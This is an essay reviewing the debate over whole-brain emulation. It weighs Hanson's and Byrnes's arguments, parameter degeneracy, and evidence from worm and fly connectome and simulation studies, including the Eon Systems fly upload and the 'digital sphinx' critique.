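In *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson gives a general reason for optimism, which Byrnes (2023) quotes at length in *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering*. Hanson argues that brains evolved to process signals robustly, so the physical variables that carry signals should be fairly isolated from changes elsewhere in the brain. Most of these signals seem to be spikes, the brief voltage pulses that neurons send, and spikes are easy to distinguish from everything else. Artificial ears and eyes work because the signals there are similarly isolated. Because brain cells are small and have limited complexity, he expects people to learn to read their states from a scan within a thousand years at most. He concludes that emulating every cell would emulate the brain, since a brain's processing is the sum of its cells' processing.

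Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, also wants a human connectome and thinks uploading could work if scientists first understood the brain's algorithms. He doubts that copying the brain neuron by neuron would work without that understanding. His example is the oxytocin neurons of a nursing mother, which fire together every few minutes, each burst releasing a pulse of hormone that makes milk flow. Neither synapses nor gap junctions link these cells. Researchers took about twenty years to explain how the cells synchronise, although they knew exactly what they were trying to explain. In a 2008 model, the cells release oxytocin and other substances from their dendrites, the branches that usually receive signals, and these substances affect neighbouring cells.

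Byrnes also points to metabotropic receptors, which start a chain of chemical reactions inside the cell instead of directly opening a channel. These reactions can alter almost anything about the cell, including how it learns and which genes are active, over almost any length of time. When an animal learns to avoid a food that made it ill hours later, the mechanism seems to involve chemical changes in cortical neurons that begin within half an hour of the taste, some of which last for eight hours. An experimenter who assumed that a neuron's response depends only on the past few seconds would be unable to make sense of the data.

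He takes another example from Marder's work, quoting the book *The Idea of the Brain*, which reports that decades of recording and modelling have not fully explained even the STG. The Transmitter's *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience*, an essay in favour of simulating whole nervous systems, lists the STG among the successes of building up from parts. Both can be right, because work on the STG produced general principles but left much about the ganglion unexplained.

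The examples are strong evidence against reading a brain mainly through its spikes, but they do not refute the weaker claim that some limited set of variables is enough. Hanson could add the local concentration of oxytocin to the set, and the 2008 model succeeded by doing something similar. If he did, however, engineers could no longer use the argument from isolation to decide which variables to measure or when the list is complete. Byrnes worries that nobody would find out until the simulation behaved correctly, and that until then the builders would have a bad model and no idea how to fix it.

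Hanson does not appear to have answered the worm objection directly. Neither his reply to Mandelbaum nor the passage from *The Age of Em* discusses the worm. Byrnes accepts that failure with the worm is not decisive. He notes that the researcher known as davidad, who had worked on emulating it, was still hopeful about emulating humans.

### What degeneracy means for a copy

Prinz and colleagues found that many sets of parameters produce the same rhythm. Because of this degeneracy, an emulation might not need the exact values, as Sandberg and Bostrom noted in 2008. But they also noted that the sets that work in models of single neurons form thin, separate regions among the many that fail, so the builder still has to fit the parameters quite precisely in relation to one another.

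Fitting brings a problem of its own. Let $\theta$ stand for a complete set of parameters, $\theta^*$ for the values in the real brain, and $B_c(\theta)$ for the behaviour they produce under condition $c$. If researchers have recorded the brain under conditions $c_1$ to $c_n$, the recordings narrow the possibilities to

$$S = \{\theta : B_{c_k}(\theta) \approx B_{c_k}(\theta^*) \text{ for } k = 1, \dots, n\}.$$

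Because of degeneracy, $S$ may contain very different sets of parameters, which could produce different behavior under a new condition such as a fever, a drug or a change of mood. Recording under more conditions can shrink $S$, and so can a scan that reveals some of the parameters directly.

This difficulty is manageable when emulating a typical worm, because experimenters can test more worms. It is much worse when emulating a particular person, because the scan destroys the brain and nobody can record from it again if two candidate emulations differ. Hayworth's side experiments do not fully solve this, because they show what is usual for a type of cell, not the balance of currents in one individual's cells. Someone who filled the gaps with averages could upset that balance, or produce a working brain that was not quite the original. Sandberg and Bostrom expected early animal emulations to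 pool data from several individuals, but thought that builders would probably have to treat every neuron as unique in larger brains.

Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity“ Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, propose judging an emulated person by a wide range of skill tests as well as by neural activity. They take the feasibility of emulation as an axiom and do not defend it. Their tests would catch many bad copies, but passing them would show only that a copy belongs to $S$ under the conditions tested.

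### What advocates ask for now

The field's position has changed since 2008, when it listed scanning, interpretation and simulation as the three capabilities needed for emulation. Its fullest recent statement, *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), puts recording brain activity first, followed by mapping structure and then simulation with a body. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues write that recordings provide firing rates and synaptic properties that "connectivity alone cannot reveal". Recording without intervening is often insufficient, because many parameter sets fit the same data, so they also want experiments that switch chosen neurons on or off and measure the effect on others.

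The advocates accept most of the rest of the objection too. Electron microscopy captures little about transmitters, receptors or ion channels, so they favour methods that also label molecules. They say that inferring function directly from structure is an unsolved problem and that models still largely omit neuromodulation. Their definition of a "minimal brain emulation" requires several interacting modulatory systems, connections that can grow and disappear, and neurons divided into compartments, but a model that meets this standard might still be inaccurate.

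Haspel, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *The time is ripe to reverse engineer an entire nervous system*, quote Bargmann and Marder approvingly. Their large group, which includes the neuroscientists Edward Boyden and Konrad Kording, blames the failure to simulate the worm on a lack of suitable data. They propose to measure every neuron's input-output function, the rule by which its activity depends on other cells' activity and its own internal state. The rule would cover effects that reach the neuron by any route, including neuropeptides as well as synapses.

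In one version of the experiment, each neuron in a genetically modified worm would have a 1-in-150 chance of carrying a protein that lets light activate it, so most worms would have one to three such neurons. Researchers would place ten paralysed worms at a time under a microscope and switch those neurons on with light. A second protein would show how the rest of the nervous system responded. Haspel and colleagues estimate that one setup could process about 50,000 worms a year, enough to test all roughly 90,000 possible pairs of neurons. Afterwards, they would preserve some of the worms and map their connections and key molecules.

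This approach would avoid the need for the missing parameters by measuring what the neurons do without explaining why they do it. It would also pool results from thousands of worms. Haspel and colleagues leave out learning because it takes longer than their recordings. If the approach succeeded, it would produce a model of how worms in general behave, with realistic variation between them. It would not show that anyone could recover what one worm had learned, which was Hendricks's point about the insulin receptor.

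The Transmitter essay goes further in one respect, by asking for molecular, wiring and activity data from the same animals. Researchers could then build a model from a worm's molecular and wiring data and check it against that worm's recorded neural activity. This would test whether a detailed enough scan contains the missing parameters.

Advocates no longer suggest that a wiring diagram is enough, and for small animals they no longer expect to rely on a scan alone. Zanichelli and colleagues expect recording every neuron in a mammal's brain, including a human's, to remain infeasible for the foreseeable future. Advocates therefore plan to learn the rules that connect structure to function in worms, flies and fish, and then apply them to larger brains, where recordings will be sparse. For a human brain, this is still close to Hayworth's 2015 proposal, with molecular labels and some recordings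 added, and it depends on solving the inference problem that Sandberg and Bostrom identified in 2008.

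## Tests in worms and flies: how much wiring predicts

In 2013 nobody could compare the worm's wiring diagram with the activity of its whole brain, because researchers could not reliably tell neurons apart in a recording. A method introduced in 2021 let them do so by marking the neurons in different colours. According to The Transmitter's *Worms help untangle brain structure/function mystery*, the first comparison showed no correlation between wiring and activity. Neuroscientists argued over the result. A clear weakness was that the experimenters had recorded only spontaneous activity, so they learned little about neurons that happened to be quiet.

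### Activating neurons one at a time

Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, avoided this weakness by activating neurons with light. They engineered worms whose neurons carried two extra proteins. One activated a neuron when light struck it, and the other glowed more brightly as calcium rose inside the cell, a sign that the neuron was active. Every 30 seconds, a laser struck a single neuron for half a second or less while a microscope recorded the other neurons in the head.

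The experiment used 113 worms and covered 23,433 pairs of neurons, 66% of all possible pairs in the head. In 1,310 of these pairs (about 6%), activating the first neuron changed the activity of the second reliably enough to pass a strict statistical test. Randi and colleagues call such pairs functionally connected, whatever route the signal takes.

Neurons joined by a synapse or gap junction were more likely to be functionally connected than neurons with no direct link, and the chance fell as the number of steps between two neurons grew. But a large fraction of directly wired pairs showed no functional connection.

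A synapse count describes only the direct link between two neurons, while a signal can also travel through other neurons on the way. To allow for this, Randi and colleagues simulated the whole network. They took the strength of each connection from the wiring diagram, inferred its sign from the genes active in each neuron, and made standard assumptions about timing. They then activated each simulated neuron and compared the predicted responses with the real ones. If $x_i$ is the predicted response of pair $i$, $y_i$ the measured response, $\bar{y}$ the average measured response, and $m$ the scaling factor that gives the best fit, the usual measure of agreement is

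$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - m x_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}.$$

A perfect prediction scores 1, and ignoring the wiring and giving every pair the average response scores 0. The simulation scored below 0. Pairs with large predicted responses tended to have larger measured ones, but the simulation got the sizes badly wrong and missed some strong responses altogether.

Randi and colleagues tested whether the assumed strengths and signs of the connections, rather than the wiring, were at fault. They chose the strengths and signs that best fitted their measurements, allowing only connections in the diagram. Agreement improved but was still poor.

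They also tried to predict which neurons tend to be active together without stimulation. Synapse counts predicted this poorly, and the simulation did somewhat better. The measured responses gave the best predictions, which supports Bargmann and Marder's view that nothing can substitute for recording activity.

These results are strong evidence against being able to predict a worm's neural activity from its wiring plus reasonable guesses. They are weaker evidence about the limits of wiring in general, because Randi and colleagues acknowledge that the simulation could have failed due to wrong assumptions about timing. Their worms were also far from normal, since the added genes slowed them to about 0.02 millimetres per second, compared with 0.15 for ordinary worms, and the experimenters held them still during the recordings.

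### Signals that bypass the wiring

Part of the mismatch came from extrasynaptic signalling, in which molecules diffuse between neurons without crossing a synapse. Neurons store neuropeptides and substances such as dopamine in small sacs called dense-core vesicles, and need a protein called UNC-31 to release these molecules normally. Randi and colleagues repeated the experiment on 18 mutant worms that lacked the protein. A smaller share of neuron pairs was functionally connected in the mutants, and predictions from the wiring matched their responses better, though still poorly.

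The neuron RID shows what a wiring diagram can miss. It has only a few weak outgoing connections, and the simulation predicted that activating it would have no effect on three types of neuron, URX, ADL and AWB. All three responded strongly in normal worms, but their responses shrank or disappeared in the mutants. The shortest wired routes from RID to these cells take two or three steps and depend on single synapses that appear in only one of the four worms mapped. But all three types have receptors for neuropeptides that RID makes.

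Randi and colleagues then searched for other pairs that were functionally connected in normal worms but not in the mutants, and found 53. In some of these pairs, the signal arrived in less than a second. Neuromodulators can therefore carry a signal themselves, as an ordinary transmitter does, as well as slowly adjust how a circuit responds to its inputs. This may be more common in worms than in larger animals, because the molecules have less distance to travel.

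Ripoll-Sánchez, Watteyne and colleagues (2023), in *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans*, mapped where neuropeptide signals could go. They linked one neuron to another if the first makes a neuropeptide, the second has a receptor that responds to it, and the two are close enough for the peptide to reach. They used gene activity data to find which cells make which peptides and receptors, and laboratory tests to find which peptides activate which receptors. The resulting network contains 34% of all possible connections if peptides act only within a bundle of neurites, and 44% if they can spread through a whole region of the body, such as the head, compared with 2.5% for synapses. Only about one in twenty of the pairs with a possible peptide link also have a chemical synapse.

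Ripoll-Sánchez and colleagues inferred these possible links without measuring any signals. Randi and colleagues found functional connections in only 6% of the pairs they tested, so most of the possible peptide links probably don't produce an obvious response within 30 seconds in a resting worm. They might still change how a neuron responds to something else, or become active when the worm is hungry.

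The peptide map supports both sides of the emulation debate. It confirms the critics' point that a wiring diagram omits a large signalling system. But Ripoll-Sánchez and colleagues recovered much of that system's layout from molecular and anatomical data, without recording any activity. Advocates hope to do the same with molecular labels. The map does not show how strong each link is or when it is active.

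### Groups and hubs

In *Diverging network architecture of the C. elegans connectome and signaling network* (2024), Dvali, Seguin and colleagues tested whether wiring might show how the nervous system divides into working groups, even if it doesn't predict individual responses. They used one algorithm to sort the same 188 head neurons twice, first by their wiring and then by the responses in Randi and colleagues' atlas. Sorting by wiring gave 20 groups, and sorting by responses gave six.

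The groups had little in common. Dvali and colleagues compared them with the adjusted Rand score, which is 1 when two groupings are identical and about 0 when they agree no more than expected by chance. The score was 0.105, and it fell almost to zero when they forced the algorithm to find the same number of groups in both networks. The main exception was the pharynx, the worm's feeding organ, whose neurons formed a group in both networks. Those neurons have only two synaptic connections to the rest of the nervous system. The most connected neurons also differed between the two networks, apart from a pair called AVE, which help the worm move backwards.

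This makes it harder to tell what a brain does by looking at its wiring diagram, but it matters less for emulation. A signal that passes through several neurons joins cells that have no direct link, so the two networks would differ even if every signal travelled along the wires. Someone with the right parameters could still calculate the responses from the wiring, however little the two sets of groups resembled each other.

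### A model with learned parameters

The strongest evidence in favour of wiring comes from the laboratory that made the atlas. Its head, Andrew Leifer, had also worked on both of the earlier studies. Creamer, Leifer and Pillow fitted a model to recordings from the atlas in *Bridging the gap between the connectome and whole-brain activity in C. elegans* (2024). The model could use a connection only where the worm has one, but it learned the strength of each connection from the recordings. Leifer's *Curriculum Vitae* still listed the work as a preprint under review in 2025.

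They tested the model on worms whose recordings they had not used to fit it. Its predictions matched the recorded responses 92% as well as separate sets of recordings matched each other. The score is relative to that ceiling because real responses vary from trial to trial and from worm to worm. For example, if two sets of recordings agreed with each other at a level of 0.5, a model that agreed with them at 0.46 would score 92%.

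Creamer and colleagues then scrambled the wiring while keeping the network equally sparse. The model did much worse, so the real wiring contains information that an arbitrary network of the same density lacks. Adding connections that don't exist in the worm didn't improve the model. With the real wiring, the model also reproduced responses between neurons that have no direct link, by passing signals through several others.

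This result is compatible with the earlier simulation's failure, because that simulation took its parameters from anatomy and general assumptions. Creamer and colleagues used the diagram only to determine which connections could exist, and learned the rest from activity. This can't fully explain the different outcomes, because Randi and colleagues had also fitted strengths and signs to the real wiring, with poor results. The two fits used different models and different measures of success. Randi and colleagues scored theirs against the measured size of each response, without allowing for how much the responses vary. It is unclear how much each difference matters.

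The success of a model with no wireless connections also seems to conflict with the evidence from RID. Leifer told The Transmitter that most signalling happens along the wires. Creamer said that wireless signalling may still be very important for any individual connection, and that variation between animals could hide some of it. A model can also match a wireless signal by sending it along a wired route that the worm does not use, so a good fit doesn't prove that the model has the right mechanism.

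### Two models of the fly

A fruit fly's brain is a harder test, with more than 125,000 neurons. Shiu and colleagues (2024) modelled all of it from the wiring diagram and a prediction of which transmitter each neuron releases. They used a simple kind of model neuron called leaky integrate-and-fire, which adds up its inputs, gradually loses the total, and fires a pulse if the total reaches a threshold. In simplified form, the voltage $v_i$ of neuron $i$ follows

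$$\tau \frac{dv_i}{dt} = -(v_i - v_0) + w \sum_j s_j A_{ji}\, p_j(t),$$

where $p_j(t)$ stands for the pulses from neuron $j$ and $A_{ji}$ is the number of synapses from $j$ to $i$. The wiring diagram supplies only $A_{ji}$. The sign $s_j$, positive for excitation and negative for inhibition, comes from the predicted transmitter. The modellers have to assume the resting voltage $v_0$, the time constant $\tau$ and the strength per synapse $w$.

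Activating the model's taste neurons predicted which other neurons take part in feeding, and activating its touch neurons identified a circuit for grooming the antennae. The researchers reported that 91% of the predictions they could check agreed with experiments. This figure does not measure how much of the brain's activity or the fly's behaviour the model reproduces. A prediction can be right about whether a neuron responds but wrong about how strongly or when.

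This is still a good result for wiring, given how crude the model neurons are. But feeding and grooming are fairly direct responses to a taste or a touch, and the worm's response to touch was also the behaviour that its wiring explained best. *Connectomes*, a review of the field, notes that such models ignore the way a neuron's branches combine signals and the differences in how easily neurons fire, and that they treat the brain as always being in one state, with no modulation or learning. Errors in the predicted transmitters also carry over into the simulation.

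Lappalainen and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, estimated the missing numbers another way. They built a network with the real wiring of 64 cell types in the fly's motion-detecting pathways, but left the properties of the neurons and synapses unspecified. They then set those properties by training the network to detect motion. The activity of its model neurons agreed with measurements from 26 earlier studies, although the training used no recordings from neurons.

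This result is the most encouraging of these for structure-based emulation, because the model recovered realistic activity without any measurements of activity. It relied instead on knowledge of what the circuit is for. Biologists have long known that these cells detect motion, but they could not write down a task for most parts of a brain, and certainly not for one person's memories. The model also covers only one part of the visual system. Lappalainen and colleagues found that the method is more likely to work when each neuron connects to few others, as is usual in real brains.

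When nobody knows the task, researchers can record some of the neurons instead. Pospisil, Aragon and colleagues (2024), in *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome*, propose combining the fly's wiring diagram, which shows the paths a signal could take, with experiments that measure how strongly neurons affect one another. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, tested how far recordings can make up for unknown neuron properties by training one artificial network to imitate another with the same wiring but different neurons. The wiring alone often didn't determine the activity, but recordings from a small subset of the neurons could be enough to predict the rest. The number of neurons that must be recorded isn't the same for every brain. The researchers also knew the exact wiring and the kind of neuron they were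 fitting, so real neurons with unknown peptide signals would be harder to predict.

### Lifelike movement as evidence

In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems said it had "uploaded" the brain of a fruit fly. Its video showed a simulated fly moving around a virtual world. Human Progress' *The first multi-behavior brain upload* gives the company's account. Eon connected a brain model, built from the fly's wiring and predicted transmitters, to a body in a physics simulation. The work drew on Shiu and colleagues' model, which, according to that account, predicts motor behaviour with 95% accuracy. Sensory signals from the body enter the brain model, whose activity is supposed to drive several distinct behaviours.

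Two weeks later, neuroscientists released a deliberately absurd counterpart, according to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*. In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) gave a simulated fly the brain of a worm. They built a network from the worm's 302 neurons, using synapse counts to set the strength of each connection and transmitters to set its sign. Sensors in the fly's body measured its joint angles, and the researchers fed these signals to the worm's sensory neurons at random.

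They placed an artificial neural network between the worm's motor neurons and the fly's legs. They trained it to copy the leg movements of real walking flies using reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a program for getting closer to a goal. The worm network did not change during training. The resulting walk was highly realistic, even though the worm has no legs and has fewer neurons in its whole body than a fly has in a tiny part of its brain.

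In Sandberg and Bostrom's notation, $O(t) = g(x(t))$, the rule $g$ turns the internal state $x$ into the output $O$. In the sphinx, the worm network supplies $x$, and the trained network is part of $g$. If $g$ is flexible enough, training can produce the right output from the wrong internal state, so lifelike movement does not show that a model works as the animal's brain does.

The sphinx doesn't prove that the behaviour of Eon's simulated fly owes as little to its wiring. Eon at least used a fly's wiring for a fly's body, and Brunton and colleagues had to choose their own task and training method because they did not know the details of Eon's. One of the eLife reviewers of *Digital sphinx* noted that the company had released no paper, preprint or code with its claims, and called its talk of "brain uploading" deceptive. Without those details, outsiders cannot tell how much of the simulated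 fly's behaviour comes from its wiring and how much from whatever connects the brain model to the body.

The reviewers also criticized the sphinx. One pointed out that Brunton and colleagues had not tested their claim that a randomly connected network could have replaced the worm's. Another said that worms crawl by rhythmic bending, so the worm's wiring might have contributed a useful rhythm to the walk. Scrambling the wiring would have settled the question, as it did in Creamer and colleagues' study, where performance dropped. A third reviewer asked how Brunton and colleagues could have discovered that their model was meaningless if they had not known it from the start. They would have had to compare its neurons with a real animal's or use it to predict the result of a new experiment, because watching it walk would not have told them.
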